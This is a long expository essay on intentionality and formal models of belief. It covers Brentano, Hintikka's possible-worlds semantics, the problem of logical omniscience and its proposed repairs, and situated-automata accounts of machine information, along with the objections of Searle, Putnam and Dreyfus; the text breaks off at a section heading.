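# Formal models of belief, intentionality and artificial systems, with the objections of Searle, Putnam and Dreyfus

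## What is intentionality, and what must an account of it explain?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at it. A belief that Venus is bright is about Venus, a fear of flying is about flying, and a street map of Vienna is about Vienna. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose. Intentions in the everyday sense are only one kind of mental state that has intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and memories.

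Logicians and AI researchers have built exact models of what an agent believes, and philosophers have developed theories on which the mind is a kind of computer. Since the 1960s people have disagreed about whether any of this work explains how a state comes to be about something, and whether the explanation could apply to a machine. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people treat several different questions as one.

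### Brentano's claim

Modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who wrote in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself" and that no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* identifies three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves; those things have a peculiar status that Brentano called intentional inexistence; and all mental states, and nothing else, are directed in this way. People who call intentionality "the mark of the mental" mean the third thesis.

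The term "inexistence" is associated with a puzzle about how mental states can be directed at things that don't exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Brentano saw the difficulty, and by 1911 he doubted whether thinking of something was a relation at all. He suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

Critics have raised two objections to the claim that intentionality is the mark of the mental. The first is that pains and moods are mental, yet it is hard to say what a pain is about. The second is that sentences are about things but are not mental states. The usual reply to the second objection is that sentences have derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because people use them to express their thoughts. The people themselves have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else.

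Read literally, Brentano's remark that no physical phenomenon shows intentionality rules out thinking brains as well as thinking computers. A physicalist, who holds that everything is physical, has to reject it and explain how a wholly physical system can have states that are about other things. An explanation that works for brains may not apply to computers.

### Intentional and intensional

Intensionality, spelled with an s, is a feature of sentences. A position in a sentence is intensional if swapping two names for the same thing there can change the sentence's truth value. Suppose Ava sees Venus in the evening and knows it by the name Hesperus. She has also heard the name Phosphorus, another name for Venus, but thinks it names a different planet. Then "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false. Without the words "Ava believes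 that", the swap does not change the truth value.

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm proposed using features of this sort to test whether a sentence reports something intentional. The test fails in both directions. Some statements about laws of nature pass it, although laws of nature are not directed at anything. It can be a law that all Ps are Q but not a law that all Ps are R, even if everything that is Q happens to be R. Some reports of intentional states fail the test, because they stay true when one name is replaced by another for the same thing. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, whether or not she knew they were the same man. Intensionality is therefore a property of some of the language people use to describe minds, and a poor guide to which things have minds.

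### Three tasks

Most of the argument concerns propositional attitudes, the intentional states that we describe with a verb and a that-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the form as "S A that P", as in Ahmed (S) hopes (A) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (P). Somebody else may doubt, fear or believe the same thing. The content of the state is what it represents, which philosophers usually give by stating the conditions under which it would be true. Belief in this sense need not involve reflection or doubt. Adults believe that they have heads, though they seldom think about it.

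The semantics of belief reports is the study of when sentences such as "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" are true. Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that a name usually stands for an object, but inside a that-clause it stands for a way of thinking of that object. Ava has two ways of thinking of Venus, so reports that use different names for it can differ in truth value. Frege's answer has known difficulties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", and his word "I" reveals nothing about how Alice thinks of him. A theory of reports has to deal with the reporter's choice of words as well as the believer's mind, which is one reason not to expect it to also be a theory of the mind.

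A theory of content must also identify the facts that make a state of Ava's brain about Venus, rather than about Mars or about nothing. Candidates include the state's causes, the purpose for which evolution or learning shaped it, and its inferential links to other states. Frege's semantics does not identify these facts, because it starts from ways of thinking that already have their objects. A formal model does not identify them either if its builder stipulates what the agent believes.

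An account must also explain why Ava's state is a belief, since she could hope that Hesperus is shining and the content would be the same. Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example of a shopping list helps here. A shopper uses the list as instructions, so if his bag does not match it, he has made the mistake. A detective who follows him may write an identical list as a record of what he buys, and if that list does not match the bag, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's, a difference philosophers call direction of fit.

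Many philosophers try to explain the difference through causes and effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, attending to a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Thinking about Q and "if Q then P", when one believes both, typically causes the belief that P. Believing that an action would bring about an event, and desiring that event with no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to act. A person who believes that P tends to assert it when conditions favour sincerity. A representation that plays this causal role is, in a common metaphor, in the "belief box".

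Philosophers disagree about whether a state's causal role also determines its content. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both questioned this in 1984, since it is hard to see how a state could represent the outside world merely by playing a part inside a system. Some philosophers reply that the role, fully described, does determine the content. Others concede that the role makes the state a representation without determining what it represents.

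### Functions, symbols and programs

Functionalism is the doctrine that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in its system, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately crude example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends in turn to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play this role. If a silicon-based state plays it in a Martian, the Martian can be in pain too. Philosophers say that these different physical states "realize" the same mental state.

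The doctrine grew out of problems with philosophical behaviourism, which tried to translate talk of mental states into talk of dispositions to behave. The translations failed because a belief on its own leads to no particular behaviour. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Hilary Putnam, in papers of 1960 and 1967, compared the mind to a machine that follows a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I₁, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O₁". Putnam's preferred version gave probabilities for the next state and the output. Because the table specifies each state partly by its relations to other states, it can include the wish to stay dry, which the behaviourist had to leave out. The table does not specify what the machine is made of, so any hardware that follows it has those states.

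A person can have many beliefs and desires at once, but each state in such a table is a state of the whole machine. Most functionalists have since preferred a method that David Lewis published in 1972. Lewis takes a psychological theory, replaces every mental term in it with a variable, and defines the mental states together as whatever states stand in the relations the theory describes.

The computational theory of mind adds a mechanism. Mathematicians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most notably David Hilbert, showed that large parts of mathematics can be done with rules that depend only on the form of the symbols. For example, one rule lets a clerk write down "A" whenever he has a line of the form "A and B". He doesn't need to know what A means, and the rule will never take him from a truth to a falsehood. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out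 rote procedures of this kind. Together, these results show how a process with purely physical causes can manipulate symbols in ways that fit their meanings.

Putnam proposed in 1961 that thought literally is such a process, and Jerry Fodor developed the idea from 1975 onwards. On Fodor's view, a thinker who believes that there is a cat on the mat stands in a certain functional relation to an inner symbol with that meaning. If she hopes that there is one, she stands in a different relation to a symbol with the same meaning. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the result as a compatibility proof, which shows that reasoning could be an ordinary causal process and still be sensitive to meaning. This is weak evidence that human reasoning actually works this way. The proof also assumes that the symbols already mean something.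 None of the theory's main proponents held that a symbol's form explains what it is about, though critics have sometimes read them that way.

Cognitivism is the view that having a mind consists in processing information in the right way, whatever the material. *Intentionality and Cognitivism*, Ronald McClamrock's doctoral dissertation at MIT (1984), defends this view against John Searle, Hilary Putnam and Hubert Dreyfus. The defence depends largely on what it means for two systems to run the same program, and McClamrock separates a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, the systems need only give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition would run the same program as one that looks up every answer in a stored table. McClamrock does not defend cognitivism in this sense. He grants that two things could match in every input and output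 although only one had a mind.

The strong sense requires that the systems compute the same function in the same way. They must fit the same flow chart, in which simple processors manipulate representations and pass them to one another. McClamrock admits that "in the same way" is vague. Even so, a machine that ran a particular person's program in this sense would share much of that person's internal organisation, so an example of a system that merely mimics a person would not count against the claim that the machine had a mind.

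His cognitivist is also modest in offering only a sufficient condition for having a mind, which is to process information exactly as some human being does. This leaves open whether octopuses have minds. As a criterion it is absurdly narrow, so McClamrock restates Searle's objection as the claim that even this criterion is met by things that have no mind.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, uses "cognitivism" for the view that the brain is a digital computer, and "Strong AI" for the view that having a mind is nothing more than having a program. McClamrock defends a view much closer to Searle's Strong AI than to what he calls cognitivism.

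### Five tests

Five demands on a theory of intentionality recur in the literature, and a theory that does well on one often does badly on another.

1. The account must fix one content. McClamrock borrows an example from Georges Rey, in which a computer goes through exactly the same states on two days. On Wednesday President Carter reads the punched cards as being about Brezhnev, Vienna and 100-megaton bombs. On Thursday the chess champion Boris Spassky reads the same punches as chess moves. If a theory favours neither reading, it has not explained what the computer's states are about. How strictly to apply the test is itself a matter of dispute, because Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations of a believer can sometimes be equally good.

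2. It must allow error. Smoke means fire in the sense that there is no smoke without fire, and for that very reason there is no such thing as false smoke. Beliefs can be false. Fred Dretske and others have tried to build content out of natural correlations like the one between smoke and fire, and Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that theories of this type have had great difficulty with misrepresentation. Millikan turns to biological function instead: a heart ought to pump blood even when it fails to.

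3. It must be fine-grained enough. Ava's two names for Venus are one illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another that involves no names. If a law connects current with voltage, a needle that indicates a current thereby indicates a voltage difference too. A person can believe that a current is flowing and have no belief at all about voltage.

4. It must connect belief with action. A sentence that sits in memory and never affects any inference or decision is a poor candidate for a belief. The account should explain why a belief leads to one action in the company of one desire and to a different action in the company of another.

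5. It must say whether the aboutness is original or derived. The punched cards seem to owe theirs to Carter and Spassky. Searle calls such cases "observer-relative" and contrasts them with the "intrinsic" intentionality of minds, the only kind that he counts as mental. Dennett rejects any sharp distinction, on the ground that natural selection produced human intentionality in the first place. A theorist who agrees with Dennett still has to argue the point, since otherwise an account of a machine's states may turn out to be an account of its users.

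### The dispute since 1962

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) introduced the standard formal model of belief, which represents a person's beliefs by the possible worlds she does not rule out. Dreyfus began his attack on artificial intelligence with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and extended it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He came to argue that beliefs presuppose skills and practices that are not themselves beliefs.

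In those years the computational theory was central to cognitive science. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, it was long the orthodox view but has since come under pressure from rival approaches. Putnam, who had proposed the theory, became one of its critics. He argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that two people who are alike on the inside can mean different things by "water" if their surroundings differ. Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) describes a man who follows a program for answering questions in Chinese but understands no Chinese. McClamrock's replies came four years later. By 1988 Putnam had also published his doubts about functionalism itself.

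The current dispute is about language models, and part of it concerns consciousness. Searle held that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it will be practical to describe some AI systems as having "belief*", which means belief without any commitment to the system being conscious. He expects that people will sometimes forget this qualification and just say "belief".

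## How do formal models represent what someone believes?

Hintikka's model represents a person's beliefs by the possibilities she leaves open. Someone who believes that it is raining, but has no idea whether the museum is open, rules out every possibility in which it is dry. She leaves open some rainy possibilities in which the museum is open and some in which it is shut. Logicians call these possibilities "possible worlds". Hintikka came to dislike the phrase, and in a passage quoted in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) he called its use "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". He had something more modest in mind, which Banick (2017) illustrates in *Intensionality and Intentionality* with a camper who packs one set of clothes for rain and another for dry weather, and who has in effect already considered two possible worlds.

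The approach spread from philosophy into AI. In a survey of AI research on reasoning about knowledge and belief, Reichgelt reports that most of it used some form of logic. One argument for using a logic was that it defines what its formulas mean independently of the program that draws the inferences.

### Four worlds and two facts

A model of one person's beliefs has three parts:

- a set W of worlds
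- a valuation V, which assigns to each atomic sentence (a sentence with no logical words in it) the worlds at which it is true
- an accessibility relation R between worlds, where wRv means that v is compatible with everything the person believes at w

The logical words work as usual. "Not p" is true at a world if p is not, and "p and q" is true there if both parts are. Hintikka's addition is the clause for belief, written B:

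Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.

Suppose Ava is indoors, hears water running down the window and concludes that it is raining. In fact the day is dry and a neighbour is hosing the wall. The museum is open, but Ava has no opinion about whether it is. It may or may not be raining, and the museum may or may not be open, so there are four possible worlds.

| World | Raining? | Museum open? | Compatible with Ava's beliefs? |
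|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |
| w3 (actual) | no | yes | no |
| w4 | no | no | no |

For simplicity, we assume Ava has the same beliefs at all four worlds, so w1 and w2 are accessible from every world, and w3 and w4 are accessible from none.

At w3, Ava believes that it is raining, because it rains at both accessible worlds, w1 and w2. Her belief is false, because it is not raining at w3 itself. The model therefore allows for error, which was one of the five tests in the previous section. Ava does not believe that the museum is open, because it is shut at w2, and she does not believe that it is shut, because it is open at w1. She does believe that it is either open or shut, since one or the other holds at each accessible world. In the model, then, someone can believe "p or not p" without having an opinion about p.

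Gaining information means ruling out worlds. If Ava reads on the museum's website that it is open today, she rules out w2 and only w1 is left.

### The usual axioms

Logicians usually adopt four axioms for belief and know them by short labels.

Under axiom K, if Ava believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then she believes that q. In symbols, the axiom is B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq).

D: if she believes that p, she does not also believe that not p.

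4: if she believes that p, she believes that she believes it.

5: if she does not believe that p, she believes that she does not believe it.

K follows from the clause for belief, whatever the accessibility relation is like. The other three are optional, and a logician adopts them by putting conditions on the relation. D requires that at least one world be accessible from each world. If a world had no accessible worlds, every sentence would be vacuously true at all of them, and at that world Ava would believe everything, including contradictions.

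Axiom 4 requires that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. Without this condition, the axiom can fail. If w4 were also accessible from w2, with nothing else changed, Ava would still believe at w3 that it is raining, because only w1 and w2 are accessible from there. At w2 she would not believe it, because she would leave open w4, where it is dry. So at w3 she would believe that it is raining but not believe that she believes it. Axiom 5 requires that any two worlds accessible from the same world be accessible from each other. In the original example Ava's beliefs are the same at every world, so both axioms hold.

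For knowledge, logicians add an axiom, T, under which whatever a person knows is true. T requires every world to be accessible from itself. They leave T out for belief because people have false beliefs. The example doesn't meet T's requirement, since w3 is not accessible from itself.

Axiom 5 is a stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who has never heard of quarks does not believe that quarks have electric charge. Axiom 5 implies that she believes she lacks this belief, even though she has no way of thinking about quarks.

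### Logical omniscience

The clause for belief implies that people believe everything their beliefs jointly entail, which almost everyone finds unacceptable. Suppose that at w Ava believes several sentences which together entail q. Those sentences are all true at every world accessible from w, so q is true at every such world too. By the clause, Ava therefore believes q at w, however long or difficult the derivation of q is.

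The assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs is strong. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether White can force a win. Anyone who believes the rules would already believe the answer, which no chess player or computer has yet worked out.

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* lists several closure conditions on knowledge called "logical omniscience", each of which has a counterpart for belief. The belief versions require an agent to believe every logical truth, however irrelevant to her concerns, and whatever follows from any one of her beliefs. If two sentences are logically equivalent, she cannot believe one without believing the other.

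In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) conceded that the assumption of omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and seems to be a grave objection to his whole approach. He had already mentioned a way to avoid the problem in 1962, though he did not favour it. The operator could be read as describing what follows from a person's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

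Robert Stalnaker objected in 1991 that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent who already believes every consequence of its beliefs. His objection counts against defending omniscience as a harmless idealization, like a frictionless plane in physics. It is especially awkward for anyone who wants to model a computer, since such an agent would have nothing to compute.

### Limiting the agent

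In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished explicit from implicit belief. An agent has fairly few explicit beliefs and infinitely many implicit ones, which include all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. Implicit belief follows Hintikka's clause. For explicit belief Levesque replaced worlds with situations, which can be incomplete or incoherent. A situation may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. Ava explicitly believes p if every situation she leaves open supports the truth of p.

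This blocks the worst results. A situation may support neither the truth nor the falsity of "quarks have charge", so Ava need not explicitly believe "quarks have charge or they do not". She can also explicitly believe "it is raining" and "either it is not raining or the match is off" without explicitly believing "the match is off". This is possible because a situation that supports both the truth and the falsity of "it is raining" supports both of her beliefs, but need not support "the match is off".

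But then Ava's failure to conclude that the match is off depends on her leaving open a situation in which it both is and is not raining, which is a strange description of someone who was merely tired. Explicit belief also remains closed under some unwanted inferences. Any situation that supports "it is raining" supports "it is raining or quarks have charge", so Ava explicitly believes the longer sentence even if she has never heard of quarks.

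Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (preliminary report 1985, full version 1988) extends Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also introduces a logic of awareness, in which the model assigns the agent, at each world, a set of sentences she is aware of. She explicitly believes p if p is true at every accessible world and is also in that set. In this model, a person who has never heard of quarks has no explicit beliefs about them. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, writes that the current standard is to equate explicit belief with implicit belief plus awareness, but he argues for a different semantics.

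Awareness accounts well for beliefs that people lack because they are missing a concept, but badly for those they lack because they have not drawn an inference. A chess player can understand the sentence "White can force a win" without having worked out whether it is true. If awareness means understanding, the sentence is in her awareness set, and if it follows from the rules, then in the model she explicitly believes it. The modeller can leave the sentence out of the set because the player has not worked it out, but then awareness means something like "has worked out", and the set only records what the model was supposed to explain.

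A third approach keeps Hintikka's clause but adds impossible worlds to the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes these as worlds where logical laws can fail, such as the law that no contradiction is true. If Ava leaves open an impossible world where the rules of chess hold but their consequences do not, she can believe the rules without believing the consequences.

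Impossible worlds make it easy to model any set of beliefs, but doing so explains very little. For any list of sentences, we can posit an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. If that is the only accessible world, the agent believes exactly what is on the list. Jens Christian Bjerring accepts that worlds where "anything goes" can model agents who are incapable of even elementary deductions. He thinks it is much harder to model someone who is logically competent but not omniscient. Such a person should rule out blatantly impossible worlds and may fail to rule out subtly impossible ones. However, a long proof is a chain of short steps. If each step holds in every world she leaves open, so does the whole proof, and she is omniscient again. A world that contains a subtle contradiction must therefore violate some elementary step, and a competent reasoner would reject that violation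 if she looked at it.

Hintikka tried to identify the subtle cases using Veikko Rantala's "urn models", in which the stock of individuals can change from one draw to the next, like balls being added to or removed from an urn. Such a world can look consistent to someone who considers only a few individuals at a time. The method is less arbitrary than admitting every impossible world, but it changes only the treatment of words like "all" and "some". Agents still believe every truth that depends on "and", "or" and "not" alone, including some that are extremely hard to check.

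Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, a 1984 Stanford thesis published as a book in 1986, starts from stored sentences instead. An agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and believes whatever it can derive from the base set by those rules, which need not be complete. Suppose an agent stores "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet". If its only rule is to infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", it cannot conclude that it is not raining without a further rule. Konolige proved that his logic is sound and complete and established a correspondence between deduction models and possible-world models. When the rules are complete, the agent is omniscient in Hintikka's sense, so Hintikka's model is a limiting case of Konolige's.

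For machines, this is the most natural repair, because it describes something an engineer could build. But long proofs remain a problem, because the agent believes everything its rules can derive, in any number of steps. A chess player may be able to take each step of an analysis and still never finish it. To model her, one has to remove a rule she actually has or limit the length of her derivations. The right limit depends on her memory and how much time she has, not on logic.

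### Two names for one planet

Even a perfect logician can lack beliefs that the possible-worlds model ascribes to her. Ava, for example, thinks that Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets. She believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is. Her mistake is about astronomy, and deduction would not correct it.

Hintikka's explanation is that a name can refer to different things in different worlds. Banick illustrates this with Walter Scott, who wrote *Waverley*. Smith believes that the author of *Waverley* was born in 1771 but does not know who the author was. His beliefs are compatible with worlds where Scott wrote the book and with worlds where Melville did. "The author of *Waverley*" and "Walter Scott" therefore refer to different people in some of these worlds, so one cannot safely swap them in a report of his beliefs.

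This works well for descriptions, but for proper names it conflicts with a view that many philosophers took from Saul Kripke, that a name refers to the same object at every possible world where it refers to anything. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus at every world, then "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are true at exactly the same worlds. A model that represents content by a set of worlds gives both sentences the same content, so in the model Ava cannot believe one without believing the other. The problem is more extreme in arithmetic. "2 + 2 = 4" and the hardest theorem of number theory are both true at every possible world, so they have the same content.

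A defender of Hintikka can say that "Phosphorus" refers to a planet other than Venus in some of the worlds compatible with Ava's beliefs, but then has to explain why those worlds belong in a description of what she thinks about Venus.

Sentential theories avoid the problem by treating a belief as a relation to a sentence. "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are different sentences, and Ava can store one without the other. But these theories can distinguish beliefs too finely. Pierre, who speaks only French, has not stored the English sentence "London is pretty", yet he may well believe that London is pretty. Michel Seymour's *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* (1992) addresses this by counting "Pierre believes that London is pretty" as true if Pierre believes some sentence that translates "London is pretty". The theory then needs a standard of translation that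 rules out "Phosphorus" as a translation of "Hesperus" but allows "Londres" as a translation of "London".

Seymour also thinks that "believes" is ambiguous. In the material sense, Pierre believes that London is pretty if he behaves in a way that would satisfy his desires only if "London is pretty" were true. Dogs can have beliefs in this sense, and people can believe a conclusion they have never drawn. Seymour accepts that material beliefs include all the consequences of what someone believes, and that names for the same thing are interchangeable in reports of them. In the other sense, which he calls intentional, to believe something is to be disposed to assent to it, and exchanging such names can make a true report false. On this view, Hintikka's omniscient agent is a fair model of material belief but a bad model of intentional belief.

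Treating belief as a relation to sentences can also lead to paradox. One example is the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, since people can know only truths, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But then the sentence is true, and we have just proved it, so we seem to know it after all. Banick notes that David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that standard axioms for predicates of this kind are inconsistent. Hintikka's B avoids this paradox because it attaches to a sentence as "not" does, without naming it. However, "Kurt knows something no one else knows" is awkward to express with an operator like B, while it is easy to express with a predicate of sentences.

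Seymour blocks the paradoxes by sorting sentences into levels, so that no sentence falls within its own range. In 2009, Volker Halbach and Philip Welch instead showed how to reduce a necessity predicate to an operator together with a truth predicate. Banick finds that an essential condition of their proof fails for almost all possible-worlds accounts of knowledge, so the choice between the two approaches still matters for those accounts.

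The psychology behind sentential models is also open to doubt. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, rejects the view that having a belief means storing a representation explicitly. He thinks believing something means being disposed to use an appropriate representation in reasoning and decisions. For example, most people already believe that 17 is less than 1,000,003 when they first read that sentence, though few have stored it. Konolige's model can count such cases as beliefs because it includes what an agent would derive as well as what it has stored.

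### Intentionality as considering several possibilities

In "The Intentions of Intentionality" (1975), Hintikka claimed that his semantics also explains intentionality. In "Degrees and Dimensions of Intentionality" (1989), he restated the claim, saying that a concept is intentional if and only if spelling out its semantics requires considering several possible situations in relation to each other. Belief meets this condition. The actual weather does not settle whether Ava believes that it is raining, so we have to look at the worlds she leaves open. Kissing does not meet it, because whether Cleopatra kisses Caesar depends on the actual world alone.

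The proposal offers an answer to Brentano's puzzle about things that do not exist. Dumoncel (2018), in *Hintikka, Husserl et l'horizon phénoménologique*, imagines a woman who hunts the yeti but not the dahu, a mountain animal of French legend. Neither animal exists, so in the actual world the two words apply to the same things, namely none. But in the worlds where her hunt succeeds, she catches a yeti and not a dahu, so her hunt has a definite object even though yetis do not exist.

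As a criterion of the mental, though, the condition is too broad, as Chisholm's test was when it admitted laws of nature, because necessity also involves several possible worlds. Dumoncel points out that 8 is necessarily greater than 4 and that the number of planets is 8. It does not follow that the number of planets is necessarily greater than 4, since there could have been only three. Dumoncel, who is sympathetic to Hintikka, concludes that intentionality is one species of modality, the mental or psychological one. This is plausible, but it leaves open what makes that species mental, which the appeal to several worlds cannot explain. Hintikka took up the physical modalities in a 1977 paper and came to speak of degrees of intentionality.

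A more serious problem, even if we consider only minds, is that the model describes the content of Ava's belief very precisely without giving any reason why a state of her brain, or of a machine, has that content. In the four-world example, I stipulated which worlds were accessible and what the two atomic sentences meant, but the mathematics doesn't depend on either choice. If we read "raining" as "the bishop is pinned" and "museum open" as "Black is to move", the same table describes a chess player, much as the same punched cards served President Carter and Boris Spassky. Putnam later turned this kind of reinterpretation into a general argument. Defining an accessible world as one compatible with what Ava believes doesn't help, because that assumes she has beliefs with particular contents.

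Sentential models do no better, because they take the meanings of their sentences for granted, as the computational theory of mind does. Seymour's theory explicitly requires this.

Banick has a related worry about perception. He finds it odd to explain how a perception connects a person to the actual world by mentioning many worlds that are not actual, and he finds less guidance in Hintikka on this point than one would hope.

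Hintikka could reply that the objection demands the wrong thing of him. Gregor Mendel worked out how traits pass from one generation of peas to the next without knowing what genes were made of. His laws were still a discovery about heredity, and they helped later biologists work out what to look for. In the same way, Hintikka's clause identifies what a physical system must do to have beliefs: somehow divide the possibilities into those it excludes and those it leaves open. David Woodruff Smith, in *On objects and worlds of thought in the philosophy of Hintikka* (1987), held that a genuine metaphysical theory of intentionality had evolved out of the semantics.

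According to Banick, Hintikka thought the interesting problem was how thoughts pick out objects, and he drew "world-lines" that connect an individual's appearances across different worlds. Suppose Ava sees a man in front of her in poor light. She sees who he is if he is the same person at every world compatible with what she sees, but not if he is Smith at some of these worlds and Jones at others, even though at each of them he is the man standing in that part of her visual field. The model thus distinguishes tracking a person by who he is from tracking him by where he appears. In odd cases such as double vision, where one object appears in two places, Hintikka's rules wrongly imply that the viewer does not see the object directly.

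Banick suggests a broadly Kantian reply to the complaint about the actual world. Perception always leaves many possibilities open, since different physical causes can stimulate the eyes in the same way. A perception that fitted only one complete world would be nothing like human perception. So intentionality may not have to single out the actual world, and if so, it is not a defect that the theory allows many worlds.

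This reply explains why a perception or a belief leaves many worlds open, but not why Ava's belief leaves open w1 and w2 rather than some other pair. Mendel's laws were connected to something observable, since anyone could count the peas. The best candidate for a similar connection in Hintikka's work is his remark that whoever prepares for more than one course of events has already dealt with several possible worlds. We could then find out which possibilities Ava takes seriously by watching what she prepares for, and do the same with a machine. But what Ava does depends on her desires as well as her beliefs, and desires have content too, which is the problem that defeated philosophical behaviourism.

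Hintikka himself appeals to causation in his account of perception. On Banick's reading, a shape in someone's visual field is of a particular physical object only if the right causal connection runs from the object's surface to her eyes. No system of worlds and accessibility relations can settle whether that connection exists, because the question is empirical. Stalnaker, and AI researchers who worked on "situated automata", made causal connections of this kind central to their accounts of content.

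## Can information and causation tie a formal model to a machine's states?

In Hintikka's model, somebody has to stipulate which worlds are accessible. In the mid-1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, computer scientists at the research institute SRI International, proposed that a machine's physical connections to its surroundings could determine this instead. Most AI researchers then held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from others it stores. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein 1985) contrasted this view with an approach he called "situated automata", which treats knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment.

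### A robot with one sensor

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), define the relation as follows, where x is some variable inside the machine:

x carries the information that p, in situation s, if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which x has the value it has in s.

Imagine a robot that looks after a museum skylight. It has one moisture sensor on the roof and one internal variable, x, which is 1 when the sensor is wet and 0 when it is dry. The robot closes the skylight when x is 1. If only rain can wet the sensor, then it is raining in every possible situation in which x is 1, so x carries the information that it is raining.

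This is Hintikka's clause with a physical accessibility relation. One situation is accessible from another if x has the same value in both. Every situation is accessible from itself, so whatever information x carries is true. The relation also meets the conditions for axioms 4 and 5, which gives the system logicians call S5. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas. The robot is still logically omniscient, but this is harmless because it doesn't have to derive the consequences of the information x carries. If x carries the information that it is raining, x also carries everything that follows from that.

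The method extends to machines with memory. Suppose the roof stays slippery for at least ten minutes after rain. A robot that counts the minutes since its sensor was last wet can then be in a state that carries the information that the roof is slippery, even when the sensor is dry. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) gives a general recipe for building such machines. The designer works out what the machine's current state and input together guarantee about the next moment, then has the machine move to the most specific state whose intended meaning is guaranteed to be true at that moment. A proof by induction shows that if the inputs are reliable and the starting state is correct, every later state will be correct too.

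Now suppose that a neighbour can reach the sensor with a garden hose.

| Situation | Raining? | Hose on the sensor? | Value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | no | 1 |
| s2 | no | no | 0 |
| s3 | no | yes | 1 |
| s4 | yes | yes | 1 |

If all four situations are possible, x no longer carries the information that it is raining when its value is 1, because x is also 1 at s3, where it is dry. It carries only the information that it is raining or the hose is on the sensor, which is true at s3. The robot closes the skylight on a dry day, but under this definition it does not and cannot have false information. "Carries the information that" is therefore like "knows that" in applying only to what is true. This definition suits an engineer who wants guarantees, but it cannot account for mistaken belief.

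If the robot's designer never considered hoses, the mistake at s3 is hers rather than the robot's, since she left a possible situation off her list. The list also affects how much information a state carries, because the formal framework starts from a designated set of worlds that fit the "intended constraints". Kaelbling and Rosenschein observe that the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more information a given state contains. If the laws of nature are the only constraint, hoses and short circuits are both possible, and x carries hardly any information about the weather.

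Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, relaxed the definition to allow correlations that are merely probable, so a state can make rain very likely on a day that turns out to be dry. Their main technical difficulty was that something highly probable given the state of one component can be highly improbable given the states of the others. They had the designer assert bounds on the probabilities to deal with this. There is another difficulty for a theory of content. However well x = 1 correlates with rain, it correlates at least as well with rain-or-hose, so choosing the content with the best correlation never favors rain, the content that could be false.

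Kaelbling and Rosenschein also define goals in terms of information. They assume one fixed top-level goal, N (for "Nirvana"), and count p as a goal of the machine if the machine carries the information that p implies N. If N is that the paintings stay dry, the robot has the goal of closing the skylight when x carries the information that closing it will keep them dry. They acknowledge that under this definition a contradiction always counts as a goal, since it implies everything. More importantly here, the designer chooses N.

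This theory was meant to cover machines, and nothing in it excludes them. But it also includes far too much else. The temperature of a pavement carries information about the air above it, and nobody thinks pavements have beliefs.

### Favourable conditions and action

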